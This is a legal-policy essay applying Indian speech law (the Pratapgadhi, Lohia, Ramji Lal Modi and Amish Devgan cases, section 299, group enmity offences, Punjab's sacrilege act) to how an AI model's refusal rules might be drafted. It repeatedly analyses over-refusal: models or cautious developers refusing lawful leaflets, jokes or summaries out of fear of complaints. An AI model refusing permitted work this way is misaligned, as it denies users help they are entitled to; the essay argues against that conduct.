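A test of how close speech is to disorder leaves open whose reaction counts. A nervous official and a seasoned voter may disagree about whether a verse is a threat. The Supreme Court of India considered such a verse in *Imran Pratapgadhi versus State of Gujarat and Anr* (2025). Pratapgadhi, an opposition member of parliament, posted a 46-second video of a mass wedding in Gujarat with an Urdu poem in the background. The poem warns whoever sits on the "throne" that its speakers will meet injustice with love and, if necessary, bury their loved ones happily. Police opened a case against him for promoting enmity between groups and insulting religion, among other offences. When the High Court asked where the poem came from, he relied partly on ChatGPT to attribute it to one of two famous poets. The government's lawyer called the attribution entirely wrong.

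The Supreme Court threw the case out. Justice Oka wrote that, under the group enmity offence, judges must assess the effect of words by the standards of "reasonable, strong-minded, firm and courageous individuals", not those of people who see every criticism as a threat to their position. He took the standard from a 1946 ruling of the Nagpur High Court, which had excluded readers who "scent danger in every hostile point of view". Oka also held that the offence requires criminal intent, and he found none because the poem mentions no religion or caste and preaches non-violence.

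Oka's standard may be the most useful one in Indian speech law for reducing over-refusal, because it does not judge speech by its effect on the most easily alarmed reader. A developer worried about complaints has a reason to design refusals around that reader.

Knowing the standard does not guarantee applying it well. The Gujarat High Court quoted the leading precedents at length but still refused to stop the case. It relied on the mention of a throne and on replies to the post, which it took as signs of disturbed social harmony. A model that searched for public reactions before answering could make the same mistake by treating angry replies as evidence of disorder.

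Courts have since tried to make police apply these principles before they open a case. The Supreme Court Observer describes three prosecutions of Nalla Balu, an activist in Telangana, for three posts about the state's Congress government, one of which called the party a scourge. The Telangana High Court quashed the prosecutions in September 2025 and issued guidelines for police. Under the guidelines, police may use criminal law against political speech only when it incites violence or "poses an imminent threat to public order". For offences such as promoting enmity or public mischief, they need initial evidence of incitement to violence, hatred or public disorder.

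In *State of Telangana versus Nalla Balu* (2026), the state complained to the Supreme Court of India that the guidelines were inconsistent with one another. Two judges disagreed with the state and left the guidelines in place. The complaint had some merit, because a post can stir up hatred without threatening imminent disorder, and if that post is also political, the two thresholds give different answers. According to ThePrint's *Telangana Police can't make mechanical arrests for harsh political posts*, the guidelines are now law in Telangana.

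Karnataka's High Court followed the Supreme Court's directions. Police had accused Sandeep Kumar, who runs the X account Karnataka Portfolio, of spreading communal disharmony after he reposted a news report about a stalking incident in the town of Puttur. In August 2026 Justice M. Nagaprasanna halted the investigation and questioned why the police had ignored the directions (James, *No Rhyme Or Reason*, 2026). In October he quashed the case and issued six guidelines of his own (James, *No Mechanical Arrests*, 2026). He had earlier ordered the state's police chief to write guidelines, according to Bhandarkar's *Whitefield police station should be renamed darkfield*.

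Most of the six guidelines, which Mehta sets out in *Karnataka High Court Quashes FIR Over Social Media Post*, concern police procedure. For example, officers should not open a second case over the same post because another person complains, and should not arrest people automatically. Two would also suit a model. Police must check that a complaint contains the elements of an offence and does not merely name a section of the code. Before alleging communal disharmony, they must also identify the intent and the communities involved. Hindustan Times' *All criticism not a threat* (2026) adds that the court endorsed the strong-minded reader standard and told the police chief to circulate the guidelines.

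A month later another judge of the same court refused to quash a case over social media posts. Gangajaliwale (2026), in *Social Media Handle Not Free License To Post Any Message*, reports that the accused had allegedly tried to run a man over with an autorickshaw and posted threats and defamatory messages against him. The two decisions are compatible because threats against one man can be crimes without endangering public order. A model therefore needs other rules for such threats.

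### The doctrine as a procedure

A model could apply these cases as a series of questions:

1. Does a valid law that protects public order cover this text? If not, public order gives no reason to refuse. Threats against individuals, defamation and insults to religion need separate rules, and for religious insult the Court has accepted a looser link to disorder.
2. What does the text, read as a whole, urge people to do? If it only discusses a subject or argues for a cause, write it.
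3. Would the action it urges disturb the life of a community? An unlawful act that affects only a few people does not meet this condition, although a law on incitement to an offence may still apply.
4. Are reasonable, strong-minded readers likely to take that action as a direct result, in the conditions in which they will read the text? Ignore long chains of guesses, and ignore violence threatened by the text's opponents.
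5. If the offence requires intent, does the conversation suggest that the user has it? Otherwise assume a lawful purpose.

If a text is dangerous on all five counts, refusal is justified, but usually only for one passage rather than the whole request.

This list is tidier than the case law. The fourth question follows the 1960 *Lohia* ruling and *Rangarajan*. A drafter who preferred *Kedar Nath Singh* could instead ask whether the text has a tendency to cause disorder, and the resulting model would refuse far more requests. The drafter of that question therefore has a great deal of influence over political speech, and most users would not learn from the case law that the drafter had made a choice.

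### A leaflet about irrigation dues

Suppose a farmers' union organiser asks a model for a one-page leaflet. The leaflet should explain that the state has raised canal rates unfairly, urge farmers to pay only the old rate, and invite them to bring their bills to a meeting outside the canal office on Monday.

In calm conditions the model should write the whole leaflet. The section that police used against Lohia is void. The leaflet does urge action, but withholding the increase is mainly a matter of debt, which the law in Lohia's case let the state recover like unpaid land revenue. If thousands of farmers join in, the state will be short of money and its collectors busy, but markets will open and people will go about their lives. A good answer might also warn the organiser, without weakening the leaflet, that farmers who withhold money could face recovery proceedings.

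Now suppose a crowd burned down a canal office in the district last night, and police fired on the crowd. The organiser asks for the same leaflet.

The call to withhold dues still looks lawful. A farmer can follow it by staying at home, and it may even give angry people something peaceful to do. The Monday meeting is riskier because it would bring those people to the same kind of building that a crowd has just burned. A model following the procedure would probably keep the call to withhold dues, leave out the meeting or suggest a different place for it, and explain the change.

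A more cautious lawyer could reach a stricter result from *Rangarajan*. The Court required the expression to be intrinsically dangerous, which suggests looking only at the text, but its comparison to a spark in a powder keg makes the surroundings matter too. During a riot over canal rates, any leaflet about canal rates might set off more violence. The union is also in a weaker position than the filmmakers, whose opponents were the ones threatening violence. The Court would not let opponents silence a speaker that way, but here the rioters may be the leaflet's own readers. Still, treating every mention of the grievance as dangerous would silence peaceful farmers because of what others did, which seems hard to reconcile with the proximity test.

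The riot also gives the government more influence over the answer. In *Virendra v. State of Punjab* (1957), according to the Centre for Communication Governance, the Court let the executive judge how serious a situation was and decide when and how far to restrict speech. The 1960 ruling made it harder to justify restrictions based on remote fears, but officials still have the best information about local conditions, and a magistrate can issue temporary orders against gatherings. If a valid order bans the meeting, the model has a legal reason to leave the meeting out.

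An official statement that the district is dangerous deserves more suspicion. Rekha Sharma's *How Free is Free Speech in India?* (2026) describes how Haryana cut off internet services in four districts during the farmers' protests of February 2024, citing rumours on social media and the risk that mobs would gather. A union would badly want its leaflets at such a time. If the model treated the government's description of the danger as conclusive, ministers could stop it from helping protesters whenever they chose, without changing the specification. The model should treat the statement as evidence and weigh it against independent reporting.

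### What the model cannot see

All of this assumed that the model knew about the riot. The Nagpur judges in 1946 knew much more than the text of the article. They noted that the newspaper was in English, had a limited circulation and belonged to a political party, and that its readers followed politics and already knew about the shootings it described. Those facts helped persuade them that the article would not cause trouble. In Lohia's case, a police officer followed him from the first meeting to the second town before reporting him, so at least one official had some idea of the mood.

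The model can infer something about the leaflet's readers from the organiser's message. If the leaflet is to be in Hindi and mentions canal bills, they are presumably farmers, but the message does not show whether they include the men who burned the office, and it may not name the district. A model with web search could look for news of unrest if it had a place name, but reports of a village riot can take hours to appear, and longer during an internet shutdown.

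Timing is harder still to judge, because the organiser may ask for the leaflet on a quiet Friday and hand it out on Monday, after a riot on Sunday night. By then the model has already answered and has no chance to reconsider. Someone else may then photograph the page, crop it to "Do not pay. Come to the canal office", and forward it to people in another district where the police have just killed a farmer. The model could not have learned this by questioning the organiser on Friday.

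One reply is that a model can judge the request as stated and leave the rest to the people who distribute the text, since the organiser, not the model, chooses when and where to hand out the leaflet. Indian courts give this reply some support. In *Pratapgadhi* the Court reached nearly all its conclusions from a plain reading of the poem, and it told police to read or listen to the words before deciding whether to open a case.

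The proximity test itself provides a better argument. If a model has no information about unrest, any riot its text might cause is hypothetical. The 1960 judgment rejected restrictions based on hypothetical dangers, so the lack of information should count in favour of writing. The comparison with a court is not exact, because in court the state can present evidence that the danger is real. Nobody argues that side in a chat, so the presumption in favour of the speaker is stronger for a model than any court would make it.

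The model's reply is right in calm conditions. If there is a riot and the organiser does not mention it, the model writes the whole leaflet, including the meeting it should have left out. If the organiser does mention the riot, the model leaves the meeting out. An honest organiser therefore gets a weaker leaflet than one who keeps quiet, and experienced organisers will learn to keep quiet. This is unfortunate, although the honest organiser loses only one line of the leaflet.

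The reply fails when the meaning of the words depends on the circumstances. Suppose the organiser wants the leaflet to end with "On Monday, let the canal office feel the farmers' heat". This is a figure of speech in a quiet district, but it could be an instruction on the morning after an arson attack. Applying the test of the strong-minded reader doesn't help, because even a courageous person in that crowd would understand it the same way.

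Unlike a judge, who receives a finished text, a model still writing the leaflet can ask where and when it will appear. It can also propose an ending whose meaning doesn't depend on local conditions, such as "Bring your bills at ten, keep the road clear and damage nothing". If the organiser says the district is calm and still wants the original line, a model with a cap on refusals should write it, though this will sometimes be a mistake.

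An agent that distributes the leaflet has less excuse for overlooking local conditions. If it sends the text to two hundred village WhatsApp groups on Monday morning, it has the send time and the recipient list, and it can check the news from the district. It should reassess conditions before sending, even if a model assessed them correctly on Friday.

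## Insults to religion: the offence closest to blasphemy

When a text may threaten public order, an Indian court is supposed to ask how close it comes to causing actual disorder. The Supreme Court has largely presumed this connection to disorder for texts that maliciously insult a religion. A specification could easily copy that presumption, but it would then depend almost entirely on how well a model can judge malice.

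India has no general offence called blasphemy, and denying a god or a doctrine is not a crime. The closest equivalent is the religious insult offence, formerly section 295A of the Penal Code and now section 299 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, which protects the feelings of believers of any religion. Pakistan inherited the same section at independence, and in the 1980s it added a separate offence of defiling the Prophet Muhammad's name, which carries the death penalty and whose text does not mention intent.

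### From a Lahore pamphlet to section 295A

In 1924 Rajpal of Lahore published *Rangila Rasul* ("The Colourful Prophet"), an anonymous pamphlet that mocked Muhammad's marriages. The colonial authorities prosecuted him for promoting enmity between groups. The Lahore High Court acquitted him in May 1927, because the judge thought the offence did not cover attacks on a dead religious leader, however offensive. Muslims protested in large numbers. That August another bench of the same court read the offence more broadly and convicted two men over a magazine article that placed the Prophet in hell, so the supposed gap in the law may already have closed. The central legislature passed section 295A in September anyway. In 1929 a young man, Ilm-ud-din, stabbed Rajpal to death.

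Justice Dipak Misra set out the section in full in a later case about a cricketer, Misra (2017), in *Mahendra Singh Dhoni vs Yerraguntla Shyamsundar*. It has four elements:

1. Someone insults, or attempts to insult. An attempt that offends nobody still counts.
2. The target is the religion or religious beliefs of a class of Indian citizens. Abuse of one priest for his bad temper would normally fall outside the section.
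3. The insult takes the form of words, signs, pictures or anything similar. The 2024 code adds electronic means.
4. The speaker has a "deliberate and malicious intention" of outraging the religious feelings of that class.

The maximum sentence is three years. Truth is not a defence, and the prosecution does not have to show that disorder followed or was likely. A court needs the government's permission to try the case, so ministers can influence which cases are tried.

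Most of the protection for speakers comes from the fourth element, which requires the intention to be "malicious" as well as "deliberate". The legislators who revised the 1927 bill added malice because a social reformer might insult a religion on purpose, to shock its followers into paying attention. B.R. Ambedkar, who later chaired the committee that drafted the Constitution, did something similar in December 1927, when he and his followers burned the *Manusmriti*, a Hindu legal text, in protest against caste. A user who asks for a speech defending that protest wants to provoke, and a model that treated every deliberate provocation as malicious would refuse the kind of speaker the legislators meant to protect.

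### The presumption of disorder

The leading case on section 295A is the Supreme Court of India's *Ramji Lal Modi vs The State Of U.P* (1957). Modi edited *Gaurakshak*, a monthly magazine devoted to protecting cows. The state prosecuted him over a November 1952 article. The trial judge acquitted him of promoting enmity but convicted him of religious insult. The High Court agreed that he had meant to outrage Muslims but cut his sentence from 18 months to 12. Modi then asked the Supreme Court to declare the section void.

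His lawyer argued that some insults to religion lead to disorder and many do not, so a law made in the interests of public order should include the likelihood of disorder as part of the offence. Section 295A covered both sorts of insult and a court could not separate them, he said, so the whole section had to be struck down.

All five judges disagreed. Article 19(2) allows restrictions "in the interests of" public order, which they considered much wider than "for the maintenance of" public order. On this reading, Parliament may punish a kind of activity that tends to cause disorder even if some instances cause none. They added that the Constitution makes freedom of religion subject to public order, so religious offences could hardly be irrelevant to it. Finally, they said the section punishes only an aggravated form of insult, whose "calculated tendency" is to disrupt public order.

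The last step is the weak one, because malice is about what the speaker wants, while disorder depends on how other people behave. Someone who prints fifty copies of a vicious pamphlet about a small, peaceful sect may well have committed the offence, although nobody expects a riot. The phrase "calculated tendency" makes this gap easy to miss, because "calculated" can mean either planned or likely. The Court never described Modi's article or asked what its readers had done, so the case gives no example of the tendency the Court relied on.

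Critics also find the ruling hard to reconcile with the proximity test, which the Supreme Court of India adopted three years later, in Lohia's case (1960). Lohia won with much the same argument that had failed for Modi. The Court "explained" *Modi* by reasoning that the wider phrase in Article 19(2) did not remove the need for an intimate connection between a law and public order. It left section 295A in place, and it could not have overruled *Modi* anyway, because both benches had five judges.

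The 1957 ruling has a reasonable defence. The malice requirement excludes nearly everything that a historian, a comedian or a sincere critic is likely to say, so the section restricts much less than the tax law in Lohia's case did. The danger of disorder is also real. In August 2020 a Facebook post about the Prophet by a relative of a Congress legislator brought crowds onto the streets of Bengaluru within hours. They burned the legislator's house and attacked police stations, and police gunfire killed three people. A government might fairly argue that prosecution comes too late if it has to wait until disorder is imminent.

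But section 295A was in force that evening and did not stop the post. Prosecution comes afterwards, and it deters only speakers who think ahead. The argument from speed is stronger for a model than for a criminal court, because a model can refuse before anyone publishes. As with defamation, though, an overbroad rule also does more damage in a model, because the model would apply it to every request.

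### A cricketer, a wink and the search for malice

Misra's 2017 judgment concerned a business magazine that put M.S. Dhoni, then one of India's most famous cricketers, on its cover with the caption "God of Big Deals". Ramalingam explains in *Dhoni's case and use and abuse of hate speech laws* that the cover showed him as the god Vishnu to make a point about how many brands he endorsed. People filed complaints in several parts of the country. In Andhra Pradesh the police declined to register one, so the complainant went to a magistrate, who summoned Dhoni.

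Three Supreme Court judges threw out the complaint. Misra repeated the statement in *Modi* that the offence does not cover insults offered "unwittingly or carelessly", and found that the allegations did not come close to meeting its requirements. Even the complainant's lawyer accepted that they might not meet the standard. Misra also told magistrates to check that a complaint contains the ingredients of the offence before summoning anyone.

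A year later Misra applied the same reasoning to Islam. The film *Oru Adaar Love* included a traditional Muslim song from Kerala about the Prophet and his wife Khadija, during which an actress winks. A man in Hyderabad went to the police, and his lawyer told the Court that he objected only to how the film had pictured the song. In *Priya Prakash Varrier and Others Versus State of Telangana and Another*, Misra (2018) held that a wink is not an insult to religion and barred further criminal complaints against the filmmakers over the song.

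These rulings mostly apply words that were already in *Modi*, although lawyers often describe them as narrowing the offence. In 1957 the Court treated the tendency to disorder as a feature of malicious insults in general. In the 2018 case, however, Misra looked for it in what the filmmakers had done, and found no "calculated tendency" to insult or to disturb public order. If judges have to look for it each time, the offence moves closer to the proximity test. But *Modi* still outranks the later rulings, so a prosecutor can rely on the original presumption.

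The judges first asked whether the complaint described a malicious insult, and when it did not, they stopped without asking how many people were upset. A model could usefully follow the same order. It would then draft the magazine cover's caption and the scene with the wink without considering the public reaction.

People accused of insulting religion can wait years for a ruling. The singer Kailash Kher petitioned the Bombay High Court in 2014 over a complaint by a resident of Ludhiana, about 1,500 kilometres away. Dangre (2025) ruled in his favour in March 2025, in *Mr.Kailash S/o. Late Mehar Singh Kher Versus The State of Maharashtra*. A developer's lawyer who saw a case like this might well advise refusing such requests, whatever the law finally permits.

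### Books that a state may seize

State governments have a second power that requires much less proof. If a book or newspaper "appears" to a state government to contain matter punishable under certain speech offences, including religious insult, the government can declare every copy forfeit. Police may then seize copies anywhere in India. Anyone with an interest in the publication has two months to ask the High Court to cancel the order, and three judges hear the case if the court has that many. The power was in section 95 of the old Code of Criminal Procedure, and Parliament kept it in the procedural code that took effect in 2024.

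*Dharmakaarana*, a 1995 Kannada novel by P.V. Narayana, shows how far this power extends. In it, Basaveshwara, the twelfth-century saint whom the Veerashaiva community reveres, tells his own life story. Karnataka's literary academy named it the best novel of its year. Then a former vice-president of India and other prominent people complained to the state government, and, according to Outlook India's *For Dharma's Sake?*, the Opposition took up the matter. The government declared the book forfeited in 1997.

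The dispute was mostly about chapter 12, in which the saint's unmarried sister appears to be pregnant. The village elders question her, she says nothing, and they tell her brother to disown her or leave. He leaves with her. Two Supreme Court judges upheld the forfeiture in *Sri Baragur Ramachandrappa & Ors vs State Of Karnataka & Ors* (Bedi, 2007). Justice Bedi called the chapter deliberately hurtful and the novel's praise of the saint "merely a camouflage". A reader could just as easily read the chapter as a story about a loyal brother and a cruel village.

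Bedi held that forfeiture prevents offences and does not punish anyone, so the government did not have to prove malice first. It was enough that the ingredients of the offence appeared to be present, and the author then had to show that they were not. Law and Other Things criticised the judges for departing from a larger bench's decision in a case about a book on the Maratha king Shivaji, and expected many readers to find the result close to absurd. When the forfeiture of the Shivaji book itself reached the Supreme Court in 2010, the judges refused to restore the ban, partly because the government's notice had not identified the communities the book was supposed to turn against each other.

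These cases leave a drafter to choose between two standards for the same words. The state would have had to prove malice to imprison Narayana, but it could seize his novel without proving it. A model's refusal to write a text looks more like forfeiture, since it imprisons nobody and stops words before they reach readers. One could therefore argue that a model may refuse whatever appears insulting and leave the user to show otherwise.

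But the law allows the lower standard only with safeguards. The government must publish its order and state its grounds, and judges can review it. When a chatbot refuses to write a scene, the user may get one sentence of explanation and no appeal. The standard for the criminal offence is therefore the better one to copy, and it also fits the default of assuming a lawful purpose.

Suppose a student asks for a summary of *Dharmakaarana*, including the disputed chapter. The order applies to copies of the book, not to summaries, and Bedi accepted that the forfeiture power does not create an offence by itself. A student who wants to understand a banned novel has no malicious purpose, so the model should describe the pregnancy, the elders' verdict and the legal dispute. The Supreme Court's published judgment includes a long English translation of the chapter, so a model that refused to summarise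 it would be withholding something anyone can read.

A request for the full Kannada text is different because it asks for a copy of the forfeited work, and copyright would probably be a reason to refuse anyway. The model should also refuse a retelling meant, in the user's words, to make Veerashaivas ashamed of their saint's family. An operator's filter that blocked every title a state had forfeited would deny the student the summary, while the user with a grudge could still get the retelling by leaving out the title.

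### Punjab's sacrilege law

States can also pass their own speech laws. Punjab's assembly tried in 2016 and 2018 to create heavier penalties for sacrilege, but Scroll's *Punjab Assembly passes bill proposing life term for 'sacrilege'* explains that those bills lapsed or did not receive the President's assent. On 13 April 2026 the assembly instead voted unanimously to amend a 2008 state law on the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture. News On AIR (2026) reported the Governor's assent six days later. The government notified the Act on 20 April, according to SCC Online's *Jaagat Jot Sri Guru Granth Sahib Amendment Act*.

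The Punjab Vidhan Sabha's *The Jaagat Jot Sri Guru Granth Sahib Satkar (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) defines sacrilege as a wilful and deliberate act, done with intent to desecrate, that hurts the religious feelings of Sikhs. Burning or tearing a copy of the Guru Granth Sahib qualifies, and words can too, including those sent "through electronic means". The sentence is seven to twenty years, or ten years to life for a conspiracy intended to disrupt peace or communal harmony. Abettors face the same punishment as the person who commits the offence.

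The Act's minimum sentence is more than twice the maximum under section 299. The Act uses "hurt" where section 299 uses "outrage", its definition does not mention malice, and its basic offence requires no link to disorder. It also protects only one religion's scripture. The meaning of spoken desecration is unclear, because the Act protects the physical volumes that Sikhs treat as a living Guru, and it is hard to see how speech could desecrate a volume. A historian's account of how editors compiled the text would lack the required intent, but a developer facing a possible charge of abetment may not want to test that in court.

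The Act's future is uncertain. In July 2026 the Anglican Church of India challenged it in the Punjab and Haryana High Court, where the judges asked how it had harmed the church (Bar & Bench, *How are you aggrieved?*). A challenger could also argue that the Act conflicts with the national code and so needed the President's assent. More surprisingly, the Akal Takht, the highest seat of Sikh religious authority, also objects to the Act. *Akal Takht rejects Punjab government's reply on sacrilege law amendments* (Bajwa, 2026) described the Akal Takht as in conflict with the state government less than six months before an election. In September the chief minister called life terms and heavy fines the core of the Act (Bajwa, 2026, *Ahead of SGPC talks, Punjab CM Mann says anti-sacrilege law can't be diluted*). By 24 November the Akal Takht's panel was still pressing for a stay on the Act, and Hindustan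 Times' *Anti-sacrilege law* (2026) reported that two attempts at a joint meeting had failed.

A national model would need a rule for whether this Act should affect its answers to a user in Kerala. If the model applies the strictest state's rule everywhere, Punjab's assembly sets the standard for the whole country. If it adjusts to each user's location, it needs that location, and a text written lawfully in Kochi can be read in Amritsar a second later. The better default is probably to apply the national offence and warn users who say they plan to publish in Punjab.

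### Two jokes

In January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Mahesh Vikram Hegde, an influencer who supports Prime Minister Narendra Modi, posted a screenshot of the chatbot telling a joke about the Hindu god Krishna. He complained that it would not joke about Christian or Muslim figures, and called this hatred of Hinduism. Other users posted similar comparisons.

Screenshots like these are weak evidence of a general bias. ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, and people share the answers that annoy them. OpenAI has also replaced that model several times since, so the episode does not show how current models behave. A proper test would change only the name of the religious figure, repeat each request many times in several Indian languages, and score how harsh the jokes are as well as how often the model refuses. It should include requests with an openly malicious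 purpose, because otherwise a model that writes everything would get a perfect score for equal treatment.

The complaint was still serious in principle. Section 299 uses the same words for every religion, so a specification based on it cannot protect Muhammad more than Krishna. The requests "Tell me a joke about Krishna" and "Tell me a joke about the Prophet Muhammad" differ only in the name, and neither suggests malice, so the model should answer both. For Krishna, it could use the stories of him stealing butter as a child, which Hindus themselves tell with affection. Muslim tradition has humorous stories too. In one, the Prophet tells an old woman that no old women enter paradise, then consoles her by explaining that God will make them young first.

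Some Muslims would object to any joke about the Prophet, even a gentle one, while many Hindus would not mind a joke about Krishna stealing butter. Equal treatment could therefore mean telling equally mild jokes or causing believers equal offence. The law favours the first reading, because the crime depends on the speaker's intention. If the user adds "make it filthy, I want to send it to the Muslim family downstairs", the purpose is plain and the model should refuse, as it should if the same request were about Krishna and a Hindu family.

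The proximity test could make equal treatment harder here. If a model had to estimate the chance of violence before telling each joke, and its training data contained more reports of riots over one religion than over the other, it would refuse more jokes about the first. The presumption in *Modi* avoids this problem by treating all malicious insults alike. Under *Rangarajan*, the state must not give in to threats from a speaker's opponents, which also avoids the problem. A specification that adopted the proximity test without this rule about threats would give more protection to religions whose followers seemed more violent.

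### Who gains from a threat

If models repeated insults to religious groups that protested peacefully but not to groups that rioted, every group would have a reason to threaten violence. After the complaint about Krishna, the easiest response for a company would have been to make its model refuse jokes about all religions. That would have treated religions equally, but it would also have rewarded the angriest people.

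Indian law has already created some of these incentives. Section 295A followed months of protest over an acquittal. In the case of *Dharmakaarana*, the author argued that the government had acted under pressure from powerful people, and Bedi answered that the government could listen to them and still think for itself. He also quoted an earlier ruling that the outrage of large groups may have "crypto-violent proneness", which could justify stopping a book. On that reasoning, a large group is better protected than a small one. People can also benefit without making threats. In the case about the wink, Misra suspected that the complainant was trying to "gain a mileage" from the police report.

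A developer might reply that it is not a court and has no police force, and that refusing one joke does a user little harm, while a riot can kill people. This is a good argument when someone is about to use the text. If a user wants insulting slogans to shout outside a mosque during a tense procession, the model should refuse because the user's purpose is evident and the danger is immediate. But most jokes are written in private for one reader, and a riot over a joke that nobody else sees is hard to imagine. The harm from refusing also grows with the number of users. It is greatest for people inside a religion who want to criticise it, because they are the most likely to upset their own community's leaders.

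The best protection is to make refusals depend on the user's malice, and to ignore other people's anger unless the text is likely to contribute to an immediate danger. Some incentive would remain, because a group that can no longer win by threatening a riot can still insist that every critic is malicious, and the *Dharmakaarana* judges inferred malice from a single chapter. Developers could make such pressure more visible by publishing every change to their rules on religion, with the date and the complaint that prompted it.

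## Hate speech: offences of promoting enmity between groups

Unlike the religious insult offence, which protects a community's beliefs, other Indian offences protect the community itself, and a speaker can commit them without mentioning a god or a scripture. People usually discuss these offences as hate speech, but no Indian statute defines that term. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, noted this in 2017 and listed relevant provisions in seven laws, including the Penal Code, the election statute and the law on cable television. Nath (2026), in *Ashwini Kumar Upadhyay versus Union of India & Ors*, reproduced the list as evidence that the law already deals with the problem.

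A developer who writes "refuse hate speech" into a specification for India is therefore not pointing the model to any Indian rule. The model would apply whatever meaning the phrase has in its training data, which might come from an American university's policy or German criminal law.

### Two statutes

The broadest of these provisions is the group enmity offence, section 196 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita and formerly section 153A of the Penal Code. It has two main branches (a third concerns drills and training for violence):

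- promoting, or attempting to promote, "disharmony or feelings of enmity, hatred or ill-will" between religious, racial, language or regional groups, castes or communities;
- doing anything that damages harmony between such groups and disturbs public tranquillity, or is likely to.

The maximum sentence is three years, or five if the offence is committed in a place of worship. As written, the first branch is very broad, because it requires no violence and does not mention intent. A newspaper column that blames one state's farmers for another state's water shortage could promote ill-will between regional groups. The 1898 version of the section protected people who honestly pointed out causes of hatred in order to remove them. The present text has no such exception, so the courts have had to set limits, and a model that applied only the statutory text would refuse far too much.

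The section may also be too narrow in whom it protects. Most companies' policies protect women, gay people and disabled people, but the section does not mention them, and it is unclear whether "communities" includes them.

A separate statute, the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act 1989, protects tribal peoples and Dalits, the castes that others treated as untouchable. Section 3(1)(r) punishes intentionally insulting or intimidating a member of these groups, with intent to humiliate, "in any place within public view". Section 3(1)(s) punishes abusing a member by caste name in such a place, and section 3(1)(u) punishes words that promote hatred or ill-will against these groups. Sentences run from six months to five years. Unlike the group enmity offence, which anyone can commit, these offences apply only to people outside the protected groups.

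The Supreme Court has recently read the caste provisions narrowly. In *Shajan Skaria v. State of Kerala* (2024), it held that a YouTube video attacking a Dalit legislator fell outside them because the insults had nothing to do with his caste. In *Karuppudayar v. State* (2025), it quashed a case against a man accused of abusing a revenue official by caste name, because the alleged abuse happened inside the official's office, out of public view. A private chat with a model is also out of public view, so the model has to consider what the user means to do with the text, as it does with religious insult.

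### Kaloo, a scholar's book and the Law Commission

Bilal Ahmed Kaloo, a Kashmiri, allegedly told people in Hyderabad that Indian soldiers were committing atrocities against Muslims in Kashmir. A trial court convicted him of sedition, promoting enmity, spreading rumours that cause enmity, and a firearm offence. In *Bilal Ahmed Kaloo v. State of Andhra Pradesh* (1997), two Supreme Court judges overturned all but the firearm conviction. They held that the enmity offences require intent and must involve at least two communities, but Kaloo had accused the army, which is not a religious or regional group.

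The requirement that two groups be involved gives a model a simple way to separate attacks on institutions from attacks on communities. The group enmity offence is no reason to refuse an angry post about the army, the police or a political party. But a carelessly drafted rule could make the model look for two named communities, and it would then allow "Drive the Muslims out of this town", which names only one. A specification should state that the audience counts as the second group.

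The dispute over James Laine's book on the Maratha king Shivaji led to a criminal case as well as a ban. Police in Pune charged the Indian publisher and a Sanskrit scholar whom Laine had thanked in his acknowledgements. In *Manzar Sayeed Khan v. State of Maharashtra* (2007) the Supreme Court quashed the case before trial. The prosecution had to show an intention to cause disorder or incite violence, and the judges looked for it mainly in the book's language and the circumstances of its publication. Khanna (2020), in *Amish Devgan versus Union of India and Others*, later attributed the result to Laine's standing. Because he was a well-known scholar who had done extensive research, the judges thought it highly improbable that he wanted to set communities against each other.

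That reasoning helps professors more than other people. A schoolteacher who asks a model for a pamphlet making the same argument has no reputation for the model to consider, and could not prove one in a chat anyway. The model can still offer to cite sources for the disputed claims, which improves the text and is some evidence of good faith.

In *Pravasi Bhalai Sangathan v. Union of India* (2014), a group representing migrants within India asked the Court to restrain hate speech by politicians. Drawing on a Canadian case, Justice B.S. Chauhan explained that hate speech lowers a group's standing in the eyes of the majority and prepares the ground for later discrimination and violence. But he gave no new orders, because he thought existing law was sufficient if the authorities enforced it. He asked the Law Commission to consider defining hate speech, and he had become its chairman by the time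 it reported.

The Commission's 267th Report (2017) described hate speech as words or signs intended to cause fear or alarm, or that incite violence. It proposed two new sections for the Penal Code:

- **Section 153C** would punish gravely threatening words meant to cause fear or alarm, and advocacy of hatred that causes incitement to violence.
- **Section 505A** would punish gravely threatening or derogatory words, used intentionally in public, that cause fear or alarm or that the speaker means to provoke violence.

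Both proposed provisions would cover attacks based on sex, gender identity, sexual orientation and disability, as well as religion and caste. Parliament adopted neither, even when it replaced the whole Penal Code in 2023. The Leaflet's *Is the Supreme Court's 'Existing Law' Argument on Hate Speech Enough?* describes the recommendation as nine years old and still unheeded.

Section 153C is shorter and clearer than section 196, and its requirement of a threat or incitement is closer to what the Supreme Court usually demands before it lets a conviction stand. A developer could use it for these reasons, but should describe it as the company's own choice of a good rule, not as an application of Indian law.

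### Content, intent and harm

The Court's fullest account of hate speech came in a case about a television debate. On 15 June 2020 Amish Devgan, an anchor on News18 India, was discussing a law that preserves the religious character of places of worship. A panellist mentioned Moinuddin Chishti, a Sufi saint whom many Hindus also revere. Devgan twice called the saint "aakranta" and once "lootera" (robber), and said that people changed their religion after he came. Viewers in several states complained to the police, who registered seven cases.

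Devgan replied that he had confused the saint with Alauddin Khilji, a medieval sultan. The complainants did not believe him. They pointed out that he had repeated the name, that the panel was not discussing Khilji, and that his apology on Twitter came at 12.12 a.m., fourteen minutes after police in Ajmer registered a case. They also accused him of cutting the words from the version on YouTube.

Khanna, writing for two judges in December 2020, took three elements of hate speech from an article by the American scholars Alice Marwick and Ross Miller. The content element concerns words that are offensive to a community and also objectively offensive to society. The intent element requires the speaker to aim only to promote hatred, violence or resentment, without any legitimate message. The harm element includes violence, loss of self-esteem, "economic or social subordination", and the silencing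 of the victims. Speech counts as hate speech only if all three are present.

He then added context, particularly who is speaking and to whom. A minister, party leader or credible television anchor has more effect than an angry person on the street, and should know what listeners will understand. Khanna used this to explain a 1995 decision, *Balwant Singh v. State of Punjab*, in which the Court had overturned the convictions of two men who allegedly shouted separatist slogans hours after Indira Gandhi's assassination. He considered it relevant that they were unknown and that nothing happened as a result. At the other end, he asked courts to be more careful about punishing harsh words from communities with a history of oppression. That allowance ends when the speaker incites hatred or violence. (The Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations document, contains a similar list of factors.)

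Good faith also protects speakers, most strongly in genuine academic, artistic, religious or scientific work. Khanna also distinguished attacks on a policy from attacks on people. Both sides of the affirmative action debate may attack the policy as hard as they like, but a speaker who uses the subject to stigmatise a caste may lose protection.

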